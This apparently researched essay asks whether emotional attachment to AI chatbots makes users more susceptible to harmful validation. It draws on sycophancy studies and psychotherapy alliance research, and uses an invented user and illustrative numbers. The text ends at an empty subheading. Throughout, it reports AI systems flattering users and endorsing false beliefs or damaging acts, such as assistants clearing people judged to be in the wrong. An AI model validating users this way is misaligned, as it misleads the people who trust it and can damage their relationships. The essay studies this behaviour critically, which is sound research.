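# Does attachment to an AI make harmful validation harder to resist?

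## What the question means and what would answer it

Many people who talk with AI chatbots come to feel close to them. Some use companion apps such as Replika, which offer a friend or a romantic partner, and others grow fond of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. These systems tend to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. It is difficult to find out whether closeness makes the agreement harder to resist, because people who feel close to a chatbot are often also lonely and often receive agreement from it.

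In an invented case, Ruth talks to an AI assistant every evening. At first she asked about recipes and taxes, but now she confides in it about her mother's illness and her quarrels at work. In March she stopped answering her brother's calls after an argument over their mother's care. One night she asks the assistant whether she was right to cut him off, and it answers yes.

Ruth feels a *bond* with the assistant, which can be as mild as liking it. If she treats it as someone who matters, seeks closeness to it and would mind losing it, the bond is an *attachment*. *Dependence* means difficulty deciding, coping or functioning without the AI. It doesn't require affection. An accountant who can no longer draft a letter without a chatbot is dependent on it, even if they feel nothing for it.

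Researchers have built separate questionnaires for attachment to AI and dependence on it. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, describes an AI Attachment Scale that covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of people, and moral regard for the AI. A separate Generative AI Dependency Scale covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Other studies mix attachment and dependence. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China and measured dependence with six indicators. These included impaired control, but also the sense that the AI understands the user, which fondness alone could produce. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* counted eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, five of which used addiction frameworks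 to study what looked like attachment. A finding about "dependent" users may therefore be weak evidence about affection.

### Feelings, beliefs and acts

The yes that Ruth receives is *validation*, a message that a person's feelings, beliefs or actions make sense or are right. If the assistant replies that the argument sounds painful, it acknowledges a feeling. If it replies that her brother never cared about their mother, it endorses a belief that it cannot check, because it has only Ruth's account. If it replies that cutting him off was the right decision, it endorses an act. *Harmful validation* means endorsing a false belief or a damaging act. The assistant can acknowledge Ruth's pain and still tell her that she has misjudged her brother.

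*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter the user when nothing warrants it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts it by what the AI goes along with: a false fact (Sydney is the capital of Australia), a distorted inference (one failed exam has ruined a future) or an emotion. In its example of the emotional kind, the AI tells a user who is furious with a colleague that she is absolutely right to be that angry. Acknowledging an emotion is close to endorsing it in such cases, because changing "you are angry" to "your anger is justified" takes only a few words but adds a judgment about the colleague.

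A reply can also be sycophantic when it disagrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *social sycophancy* for affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. Suppose Ruth had written that she thought she had treated her brother badly. A reply that she did nothing wrong would contradict her but still flatter her.

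Whether the AI's agreement does harm depends on facts outside the chat. If the brother has been stealing from their mother, agreeing may be good advice. Telling harmful validation from accurate support therefore requires some outside standard. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models cleared the poster in 51% of those cases. A forum vote is a rough standard, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs probably reflects American norms.

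### Whether "attachment" is the right word

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly. *AI in Psychotherapy* gives the 1969 definition by John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory. An attached person seeks to be near someone, feels safe in their presence, treats them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Neither frequent use nor a parasocial relationship, the one-sided tie of a fan to a celebrity, meets that standard.

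In a review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo applied the strict definition of attachment to research on robots and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports their conclusion that these bonds can mean a great deal to people, but that existing studies don't show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review covers 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed and two preprints. It is a critical narrative review, so the team interpreted the studies and did not pool their numbers. The search logs had not survived, so the team rebuilt the set by checking each source against published records, and they don't present it as exhaustive. With only a dozen studies spread across physical robots, scripted chatbots and newer generative systems, the review supports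 little more than the conclusion that nobody has yet shown such attachment or addiction.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School is much more willing to speak of attachment. A Harvard account of his argument calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. It also mentions a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, so attachment may depend as much on the product as on the user.

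The best evidence for strict attachment concerns separation. Lakhan describes work by De Freitas and colleagues on 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. They studied how users reacted when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and when the arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025 left some ChatGPT users with a companion that seemed colder. People reported sadness and felt they had lost a friend or partner, and some tried to get the old companion back. Boles (2026) also reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve after a personality update. But Lakhan calls the evidence for the secure base tentative.

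That gap probably matters less here than it does to attachment theorists. Whether Ruth believes what the assistant says about her brother has little to do with whether it makes her bolder in the rest of her life, but it plausibly has a lot to do with whether she turns to it when she is upset and would hate to lose it. The looser sense of "attachment" defined above is therefore good enough, as long as nobody takes it to mean the tie between a child and a parent. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a separate term for bonds with AI, which would avoid that confusion but add jargon.

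Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, point out a difference from human ties that bears on validation. A chatbot can change a user's moods and habits, while the user can change only the chatbot's replies. The chatbot also makes only superficial requests, so they argue that such relationships may reinforce undesirable behaviour. If Ruth treated a friend as she treated her brother, the friend would eventually object on her own behalf.

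### Four explanations for one correlation

Suppose a survey found that people who are more attached to a chatbot are also more certain that they were right in their last family quarrel. At least four causal explanations would be consistent with this result.

The most obvious possibility is that attachment strengthens the effect of validation. Ruth would be more influenced than a casual user by the same agreement because she is attached to the assistant. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* offers a mechanism in which attachment to a conversational AI may come before trust and may make the user more willing to rely on its recommendations. Taken literally, though, this should also apply to unwelcome recommendations. An assistant that Ruth trusts might be more likely than a stranger to persuade her to ring her brother, and psychotherapists rely on something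 similar in the working alliance between therapist and client.

Validation could also cause the attachment. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies, and those who got the sycophantic ones trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Trust after a single exchange is much weaker than attachment, but it may be a first step toward it. Ruth may be attached because the assistant has agreed with her for six months, and that agreement alone may explain her certainty.

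Loneliness, or distress more generally, could also cause both attachment and difficulty resisting harmful validation. A lonely person has more reason to bond with a chatbot and fewer friends to dispute her version of events. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to push people toward chatbots for company, and that use may in turn have made them lonelier. However, Lakhan notes that loneliness was associated with the AI Attachment Scale's items on replacing people, but not with attachment overall. Loneliness is therefore a more plausible common cause in users who have replaced people with an AI than in users who are only fond of one.

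The bond might instead work indirectly, without making Ruth more credulous. The AI might agree more with attached users; Du and colleagues suggest that systems are more sycophantic when the user frames the AI as a companion. Or Ruth's evenings with the assistant might replace time with other people, such as the aunt who would have taken the brother's side. Attachment would then be a cause of Ruth's conviction, but only because she hears more agreement or less dissent.

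All four could be true of the same person, but distinguishing them matters because they need different fixes. A developer can stop an AI from agreeing more with attached users by making its answers the same for everyone, but that won't help if attached users believe the same answer more than other users do.

### The test, with invented numbers

The claim that a bond strengthens validation is a claim about *moderation*, a pattern in which the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. To test it, an experimenter would show attached and weakly attached users the same replies, decide at random who gets a validating one, and fit this equation:

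conviction = b0 + b1(validation) + b2(attachment) + b3(validation × attachment)

Conviction is how sure the user is that they were right, on a scale from one to seven. Validation is 1 if the reply validates and 0 if it doesn't, and attachment is 1 for attached users and 0 for weakly attached ones. b0 is the conviction of weakly attached users without validation, b1 is how much validation adds to it, and b2 is how much surer attached users are than weakly attached ones without validation. The question is whether b3, which is how much more validation adds for attached users than for weakly attached ones, is above zero.

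These figures are made up to show the arithmetic:

| | Without validation | With validation | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly attached users | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Attached users, if the bond adds nothing to validation | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Attached users, if the bond strengthens validation | 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

For weakly attached users, b0 = 4.0 and b1 = 0.6. Attached users start at 4.5, so b2 = 0.5. Together, these three terms predict 5.1 for an attached user who gets validation. If the experiment finds 5.1, b3 = 0. If it finds 5.7, b3 = 0.6, and validation has moved attached users twice as far as weakly attached users.

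The case where b3 = 0 is easy to misread. Attached users still end up at 5.1, compared with 4.6 for everyone else. Anyone who surveyed only people whose chatbot had agreed with them would see that gap and might well blame attachment, even though the attached users were already half a point more certain before they read the chatbot's reply.

Estimating b3 also takes a lot of people. It is a difference between two differences, and with four equal groups its margin of error is twice that of validation's average effect. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, and the sycophantic AI raised their sense of being right by 1.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.23. If half of them had been attached users, the margin on b3 would have been roughly 0.45. A b3 of 0.6 would then be distinguishable from zero, but a b3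 of 0.3 would not, even though it would make a 0.6-point effect half as large again.

Even a clearly positive b3 would not show that attachment makes validation harder to resist, because validation is randomly assigned but attachment is not. If lonely people are both more attached and more easily swayed by any agreeable voice, b3 will be positive even if attachment has no effect. To adjust for this, the analyst needs to include the product of loneliness and validation as well as loneliness itself. A published example of a moderation pattern has the same weakness in a stronger form. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a questionnaire study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, partly through stronger emotional attachment to the AI. The pattern was more marked in those who saw the AI as humanlike.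 Because the data were all self-reported and nothing was randomly assigned, the study identifies who is at risk but does not establish why.

### Why nobody can hand out a bond

Ideally, an experiment would also randomly assign attachment. Experimenters can assign an app, a persona or a daily schedule, but they cannot assign affection, which takes time and depends on what the user puts in. The full experiment would also be ethically problematic, because it would make people attached to a machine in order to mislead them about their families. A four-week trial with 981 participants, which Lakhan discusses, illustrates the practical problem. The researchers randomly assigned the mode of interaction and the topics of conversation, and neither had a significant effect on loneliness or socializing. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but because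 they chose how much to use it, their heavy use may have been a result of loneliness and dependence rather than the cause.

So researchers use substitutes for attachment. The easiest to randomize is a warm style. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, varied whether a reply sounded humanlike or machinelike. But a friendly tone doesn't give the user a shared history with the AI or a relationship to lose. Warm wording can also turn into agreement, and then the experiment has varied both tone and agreement.

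Trials can give participants a history with an AI by assigning weeks of contact with one built to seek a relationship, but participants may not form a bond with it. PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes users who came back often, out of boredom or to manage anxiety, without much emotional intimacy. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly notes that people who use AI the same amount may enjoy it casually or rely on it heavily to manage their emotions. If a month of assigned chatting doesn't make people more persuadable, perhaps bonds don't matter, or perhaps few participants formed one.

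Asking people how close they feel to an AI addresses the bond directly, but it gives up random assignment and relies on people knowing how attached they are, which they may not. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. People can behave this way without being attached, but such a wide gap suggests that some attached users would be classed as "weakly attached". That would make the groups less distinct and tend to pull b3 toward zero. Also, a user who rates her closeness just after the AI has taken her side may be reporting the pleasure of being agreed with.

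Lakhan proposes, for a different purpose, an experiment that comes closer. It would compare a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant, matched as closely as possible on ability, memory and speed. To answer Ruth's question, the experiment would recruit people who are already attached and randomly assign either their own companion or a new assistant to deliver the same validating words, with a neutral reply from each for comparison. Random assignment would make loneliness equal, on average, in both groups. If validation from the familiar companion influenced people more, that would be good evidence that the relationship adds to the effect. The experiment would not quite separate affection from trust based on past accuracy, since Ruth might believe her assistant about her brother simply because it had been right about her taxes.

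## What psychotherapy research shows about bond, rupture and dependence

Psychotherapists form close relationships with their clients and sometimes have to tell them things they would rather not hear. Researchers have studied these relationships for decades, which makes them a useful comparison for Ruth and her assistant. Clients tend to do better when they trust their therapist and the two agree about the work, probably in part because trust makes hard tasks bearable. But clients also go along with things they privately doubt, and a therapist can mistake this for progress.

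### What the bond is for

Bordin (1979) gave the most widely used account of the relationship between therapist and client in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*. He argued that every psychotherapy contains a *working alliance* with three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and an emotional bond. If Ruth saw a therapist, their goal might be to understand why her talks with her brother go so badly. One task might be to write down what she said just before each argument got worse. The bond would include her trust that the therapist was on her side while she did this.

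Different therapies need different bonds. Keeping a daily record of one's behaviour takes some basic trust, but Bordin thought people need deeper trust and attachment to explore their most private feelings. He also wrote that psychodynamic therapists, who look for lasting patterns in how a client thinks and feels, often begin by pointing out how clients contribute to their own unhappiness. He accepted that this makes no sense for someone who is going hungry or whose life is in danger. For Ruth, though, it would mean looking at her own part in the quarrel, which her assistant never asked her to do.

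Ardito and Rabellino (2011), in *Therapeutic Alliance and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, summarize Bordin's view that the alliance enables clients to accept, follow and believe in the treatment but does not heal anyone by itself. Hatcher (2010), in *Alliance Theory and Measurement*, thinks the bond belongs to the alliance only if it supports the work. People can like and respect each other and still get nothing done together. He also suggests that each therapy may have an optimal level of liking and trust, above which the bond interferes with the work. A client who idealizes her therapist, for example, may do every exercise willingly but be unable to admit that she is angry with him.

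On this account, the value of a bond depends on what it makes the client willing to do. The trust that leads Ruth to keep a diary of her arguments could also lead her to accept a therapist's mistaken theory about her brother.

### How well the alliance predicts recovery

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), the largest meta-analysis for adults, pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 clients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The average correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). The alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes (the square of the correlation).

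To illustrate roughly what a correlation of 0.278 means, suppose that half of all clients have a strong alliance and half of all clients do well. Then 64% of clients with a strong alliance would do well, compared with 36% of the others. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower correlation for children and adolescents, 0.17 across 62 studies.

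Little of the correlation between the therapeutic relationship and recovery seems to come from clients who like their therapists and so rate both generously. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 when clients rated the outcome, 0.22 when independent observers did, and 0.23 for other sources such as days of sobriety or readmission to hospital.

Generosity may matter more when people judge a single conversation. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* (Rilveria, 2026) followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines over eight to ten sessions. People's ratings of the alliance mainly predicted how good they thought the next session was. There was weaker evidence that these ratings predicted judgements of severity or improvement. Ruth's feeling that an evening's chat helped her may likewise depend more on her fondness for the assistant than on whether it helped.

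A bigger problem for the comparison is that the alliance scores behind the 0.278 correlation with recovery measure more than affection. Alliance questionnaires ask whether client and therapist agree on what to work on, as well as whether they respect each other. The studies used 39 instruments, and even the best-established ones share less than half their variance. Some of the bond may also result from the treatment itself. Hatcher describes a study in which clients said that techniques aimed at their symptoms did more to engage them in therapy than anything the therapist did to build the relationship.

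The correlation between alliance and outcome was only 0.14 for substance use disorders and 0.15 for eating disorders, where treatment often asks people to give up behaviour they rely on to cope. If the bond's main use is to make hard tasks tolerable, as Bordin suggests, we might expect the alliance to matter most in these treatments. The low correlations are weak evidence against him, because many of the substance-use studies counted dropping out as a bad outcome, and Flückiger and colleagues point out that people leave such programmes for many reasons. But the correlations also give little support to the idea that a good relationship is enough to get people to do what they least want to do.

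### Whether the alliance causes recovery

A client who starts to feel better in the second week may credit her therapist and rate their relationship highly. Her rating of this alliance would then predict her recovery, even though the alliance had not caused it.

Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation with 66 studies that reported the correlation both before and after adjusting for other factors, such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had already improved. Adjustment reduced the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.22, which was not a statistically significant difference. So early improvement probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. But each study could adjust only for the factors its researchers had chosen to measure.

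A stronger test compares each client with herself over time. If Ruth is trusting and also recovers quickly from setbacks, she may have both a good alliance and a good outcome, and comparing her with other clients would wrongly suggest that one caused the other. Researchers can avoid this by checking whether her symptoms were milder than usual in the weeks after sessions when her alliance was better than usual for her.

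Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this for 5,350 clients in 17 datasets, using the first seven sessions of therapy. Clients typically reported their symptoms at the start of a session and rated the alliance at the end, so the researchers could check both directions:

- from the alliance at the end of one session to symptoms at the start of the next
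- from symptoms at the start of a session to the alliance at the end of it

A better alliance was followed by milder symptoms, and milder symptoms were followed by a better alliance. Both links were statistically significant, and the researchers describe the pattern as an upward spiral. Early improvement therefore explains part of the correlation between alliance and symptoms, but the alliance still predicts later symptoms. The link from alliance to later symptoms was stronger in clients whose alliance was better overall.

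This design rules out stable differences between people as an explanation, but not circumstances that change from week to week. If Ruth's mother came home from hospital on a Monday, Ruth might rate Tuesday's session highly and still feel better a week later, even if the session had no effect.

Flückiger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't randomly assign clients to strong or weak alliances with their therapists. The same is true of attachment to an AI. Researchers can, however, train therapists to build better alliances. In one study that Hatcher describes, clients of therapists who had this training reported better alliances and possibly better outcomes, but the study had too few participants to be sure.

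*The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* cites a study of people with psychosis in which attending more sessions helped only those who had a strong alliance. This is close to the moderation pattern that Ruth's case requires, because the relationship changed how much people benefited from the same treatment. If that result is typical, a bond could also change how much bad advice influences people, but therapy researchers have had little reason to test that.

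#### Therapist or client?

A good alliance might depend on a skilled therapist, on a client who gets on with most people, or on an unusually good match between the two. Van Benthem and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 203 clients aged 13 to 23, who rated their alliance with one of 61 therapists after the first session. If some therapists were much better at building alliances, clients of the same therapist should have given similar ratings, but differences between therapists accounted for only 0.8% of the variation. The remaining 99.2% came from the client or the particular pairing. Clients who reported a stronger alliance than their therapist's other clients were more likely to be doing well four months later.

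The study couldn't separate the effect of the client from the effect of the client's match with the therapist, because each client rated only one therapist. A young person who would like any therapist looks the same in the data as one who has found the right therapist. Fourteen of the therapists had only one client in the study, which makes it hard to tell what clients of the same therapist had in common.

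Other research suggests that therapists play a larger role. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average treat their clients somewhat more successfully. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists' average alliances mattered more than differences between one therapist's clients. Therapists with fairly similar ratings may still differ in ways that matter for recovery. The study of young people could hardly have detected this, since it found almost no difference between therapists.

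If bonds with AI work the same way, one assistant could leave most users indifferent and a few deeply attached. A developer who looked only at average closeness would miss the people most at risk.

### Rupture and repair

Even good alliances have *ruptures*, which are breakdowns in agreement about goals or tasks, or strains in the bond. The psychologists Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran divided ruptures into two kinds. In a *confrontation* rupture, the client challenges the therapist or the work, for instance by complaining that the sessions are useless. In a *withdrawal* rupture, the client disengages, perhaps by giving short answers or changing the subject. Therapists can also confront or withdraw.

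A rupture can happen without the bond weakening first, for example when a client is still fond of a therapist but hates what the therapist asks them to do. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures* analysed 221 client records from a training clinic and found that disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely to lead to a rupture than a worsening bond was.

Suppose the therapist suggests that her silence toward her brother is making things harder for their mother. Ruth says he is probably right, then starts talking about a problem at work. Safran and Muran's approach would go roughly like this:

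1. The therapist notices that she agreed quickly and changed the subject.
2. He says so without blaming her, and asks how his remark felt.
3. Ruth says that he sounded like her brother, who always accuses her of not doing enough.
4. The therapist treats her reaction as understandable and accepts his share of the responsibility, because he had not asked what she already does for her mother.
5. They go back to the question of the phone calls and agree on how to approach it.

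*Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists the main strategies behind these steps: inviting discussion of the problem, exploring and validating the client's experience of it, and taking at least partial responsibility. The therapist can apologize for how he raised the subject and still think that Ruth should ring her brother. If an AI drops its objection as soon as the user sounds hurt, it ends the tension without repairing the rupture.

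The evidence that repairing ruptures improves outcomes is much more limited than the evidence on the alliance as a whole. The figures come from Flückiger and colleagues, *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026), and *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, which summarizes two meta-analyses of repair.

| What researchers correlated with good outcomes | Studies or samples | Clients | Correlation |
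|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the alliance | 295 | over 30,000 | 0.28 |
| Ruptures | 4 | 301 | −0.21 |
| Repair, earlier meta-analysis | 3 | 148 | 0.24 |
| Repair, later meta-analysis | 11 | 1,314 | 0.29 |

The confidence interval in the later meta-analysis of repair runs from 0.10 to 0.47, so the true link between repair and outcome could be weak or fairly strong. The sample of studies on ruptures is small partly because of poor reporting. Babl and colleagues found 27 eligible studies, but only four reported the size of the link between ruptures and outcome. Babl and colleagues also did not test whether repair makes ruptures less harmful, which is the claim that matters most here.

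Some of the research on repair may overstate its benefits. *Crisis-repair sequences* points out that some researchers left out clients whose alliance got steadily worse or who ended therapy with an unrepaired rupture, and these clients were likely to have poor outcomes. Clients who can talk through a disagreement may also be more likely to recover anyway. Training therapists in repair would be a better test, but the later meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of such training on outcomes.

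Safran and Muran's approach may also suit only some people. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose making repair the centre of treatment for some clients, adding it as a module for others, and leaving it out for the rest, depending on how each person tends to handle strained relationships. They say the scheme still needs testing.

### When agreement hides a problem

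Ruth's quick "you're probably right" was a withdrawal. Many researchers spot ruptures in recorded sessions using a rating system that counts deferential and appeasing behaviour as a sign of withdrawal. A client who nods, does her homework and never objects may be working well with her therapist, or she may have stopped telling him what she thinks.

Questionnaires don't reliably tell these clients apart. Babl and colleagues note that researchers who look for sudden drops in alliance scores can miss withdrawal ruptures and ruptures that the pair repairs within a session. *You can't really have a relationship with them* describes a teenager called Morgan who dropped out of therapy, although Morgan and the therapist both rated the alliance just above average at every assessment. The scores fell gradually but never looked alarming. In *Views of the therapeutic alliance*, an analysis of ratings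 by 176 clients found that they saw an absence of disagreement as part of a good alliance.

Flückiger and colleagues include a conversation that shows how a therapist can handle a client who is too willing to agree. It comes from the fifth session of cognitive behavioural therapy for generalized anxiety, with personal details changed. The client said the therapist was the expert and could be trusted to show the best way forward. The therapist thanked the client for the trust but said they needed a shared understanding of the problem. The client then called the planned thought diary "damned silly stuff" but offered to start it anyway because of the therapist's role.

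If the therapist had accepted that offer, the client would have complied but written little in the diary. He kept asking instead, and uncovered a good reason to hesitate that the client's trust in him had hidden. The client admitted to being afraid of what an honest look might reveal. The therapist also asked whether the client's wife was reading the diary, and learned that the client had thought of discussing it with her but was now unsure.

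Clients often keep their doubts about therapy to themselves. In a study published in 1994, the psychologist David Rennie played 14 clients recordings of sessions they had just finished and asked what they had been thinking. Many had doubted the therapist's approach without saying so. They were afraid to criticize, wanted to meet the therapist's expectations, or felt they owed the therapist something. In 2016 Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published a survey of 547 therapy clients in which 93% said they had lied to their therapist at least once. About 73% had lied about the therapy itself, for example by pretending it was helping more than it was.

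These two studies show that people who come for help with their problems still hold back their objections, even when holding back makes the help worse. Neither study shows that clients hide more when they feel closer to their therapist. Gratitude and the fear of hurting someone would lead clients to hide more, but a strong bond could just as well make it easier to speak frankly.

Therapists can also have reasons to avoid a subject. A therapist who dislikes conflict and a client who dislikes criticism may settle into pleasant sessions in which nobody mentions the client's drinking. Clinicians call this *collusion*. Bordin gives the example of prison staff and inmates, who typically agree to get through their time together with as little upset as possible, even where the prison is supposed to reform people. Both sides cooperate and would probably report few disagreements, but they have replaced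 the original goal with an easier one.

### Depending on a therapist

A client can depend on a therapist without any rupture or dishonesty. In 2018 the psychologist Naline Geurtzen and colleagues published a questionnaire that divides *care dependency* into submissive reliance on the therapist, a need for contact, and the sense of having no alternative. Of the three, the need for contact is closest to attachment.

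Some dependence may be part of the treatment. Bordin distinguished therapists who act as caretakers from those who act as consultants. He wrote that in psychoanalysis the therapist temporarily takes over some of the client's responsibility for directing the work, so that the client can let her thoughts wander. He expected the bond to be especially important from the beginning for clients who were openly dependent. He thought that it might put off people who resist depending on anyone at first, but that they would need it later.

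It is hard to tell useful reliance from the kind that keeps a client from coping alone. A therapist might help Ruth plan a call to her brother and then expect her to make the next one without help. If she still needed to rehearse every call a year later, her trust in the therapist would have become part of the problem, even if she spoke warmly of him.

### Validation with pressure to change

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) addresses the tension between accepting clients and challenging them. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed it for chronically suicidal people, many of whom had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense emotions and unstable relationships. Clients felt criticized and misunderstood when she focused on changing their behaviour, but their lives stayed unbearable when she focused on accepting them as they were. She therefore asked therapists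 to do both, often in the same conversation.

Validation in DBT means finding what makes sense in a client's reaction and telling her so. A behaviour can make sense given her history and still work against what she wants now. The therapist acknowledges that it makes sense without endorsing it. With Ruth, a DBT therapist might say that anyone would dread calls that end in shouting. He might then point out that she has heard nothing about her mother's last two hospital visits, and ask her to practise a five-minute call.

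A small 2002 trial by Linehan and colleagues gives some idea of what validation and methods for change each contribute to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT). They randomly assigned 23 women with borderline personality disorder and heroin dependence to either DBT or a 12-step programme combined with a therapy that kept DBT's validation but left out its methods for change. All the women also received medication for their addiction. Everyone in the validation group stayed for the full year, compared with 64% of the DBT group. Opiate use fell in both groups, but it rose again in the validation group during the last four months of treatment, while the DBT group kept its gains.

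The sample of women was small and only one group had a 12-step programme, so the trial can't establish that validation keeps people in treatment or that pressure to change makes the benefits last. But the therapy that kept every client in treatment did not do better at keeping them off heroin, which is a reason for caution about judging an AI companion by how many users come back.

### What carries over to an AI

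Bordin proposed that a bond makes people more willing to accept guidance and act on it. This is the idea that most plausibly carries over from therapy to AI, and it would apply to an AI's corrections as much as to its flattery.

High closeness scores carry over less well from therapy to AI. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* cites a study in which users' alliance ratings for a self-guided app were comparable to those for human therapists. But a rating of a therapist describes a relationship with an agreed purpose. Ruth and her assistant never agreed on a goal, so by Hatcher's standard her bond with it supports no particular work, and nobody can say whether the bond is helping.

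Therapists also work within limits that most chatbots lack. They train for years, and many discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, who may notice that a therapist has begun to take a client's side in every quarrel. Sessions have a fixed length, and many treatments have an agreed end. In the four studies that Babl and colleagues pooled, the average treatment ranged from 15 to 36 weekly sessions. Ruth could have that many conversations with her assistant in about a month, with no planned end. Clients still come to harm despite these safeguards, but the safeguards give someone other than the client a reason to ask whether the relationship is helping.

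Deference may also work differently with an AI. Rennie's clients held back partly because they didn't want to hurt or offend their therapist. Ruth may feel freer to tell an AI that it is wrong, although someone who treats it as a friend might still hold back for the same reason. With a sycophantic assistant, most of the deference comes from the AI. A therapist who suspects that a client is only being polite can ask what the client really thinks. When Ruth's assistant agrees that she was right to cut off her brother, she has little reason to check whether it is just going along with her, because it has told her what she hoped to hear.

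## How a bond with an AI forms and what validation adds to it

Ruth may have grown fond of her assistant because it agreed with her, or just because she talked to it on about 180 evenings in six months. If agreement creates attachment, or if frequent use increases both attachment and the agreement users receive, then attached users will also receive the most validation, even if attachment doesn't make them more credulous.

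### What alliance scores for chatbots measure

Researchers now give chatbot users versions of the questionnaires that therapy clients fill in about their therapists. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 88 parents in Argentina and Paraguay seeking help with their children's behaviour. The parents attended online groups led by a therapist and practised between meetings with a chatbot called Pat. They rated Pat on a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers goals, tasks and bond and is normally scored from 1 to 5.

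In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 people in Belgium who had used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support. Their questionnaire, the Digital Working Alliance Inventory, has six items, and total scores range from 6 to 42.

The table lists these scores alongside figures that Mostovoy and colleagues quote for human therapists and for two mental health chatbots, Wysa and Woebot. The last column shows how far up its scale each mean lies, from 0% (the lowest possible score) to 100%.

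| Who gave the rating | Scale | Mean | Position on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents using Pat, weeks 4 to 12 | 1–5 | 4.04–4.10 | 76–78% |
| Clients of human therapists | 1–5 | about 3.8 | 70% |
| Wysa users | 1–5 | 3.75 | 69% |
| Woebot users | 1–5 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Belgian public, mostly using ChatGPT | 6–42 | 29.1 | 64% |
| Belgian students, mostly using ChatGPT | 6–42 | 26.4 | 57% |

The scores don't show that parents were closer to Pat than clients are to their therapists. A therapist chose the exercises that parents did with Pat, so the scores may partly reflect the therapist's work, as Mostovoy and colleagues acknowledge. The data also can't show that the scores were as stable over time as they look, because 59 of the 88 parents answered only once and the averages for different weeks come mostly from different people. At week 8, parents' ratings of the bond varied about twice as much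 as their ratings of the tasks, which means they largely agreed that the exercises suited them but not on whether they felt close to Pat.

The Belgian scores are also hard to interpret because Bernaerts and colleagues didn't tell people which chatbot to have in mind and hadn't validated their Dutch translation of the questionnaire. They found that people with higher scores used chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.36 among students and 0.26 among the public). Feeling an alliance may lead people to use chatbots more, or frequent use may produce that feeling.

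Scores on even a well-validated alliance questionnaire would be hard to interpret for an AI that agrees with everything. A therapist can refuse a client's goal or argue for a different one, so agreement between them is informative. If Ruth tells a sycophantic assistant that she wants to stop feeling guilty about her brother, it will probably accept that goal. She could then truthfully give it the top score for agreement on goals. Her alliance score would partly measure the assistant's sycophancy, so the questions themselves would produce a correlation between alliance and validation. Direct measures of closeness, or of how much a user minds parting from the AI, avoid most of this problem.

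### Feeling validated and feeling close

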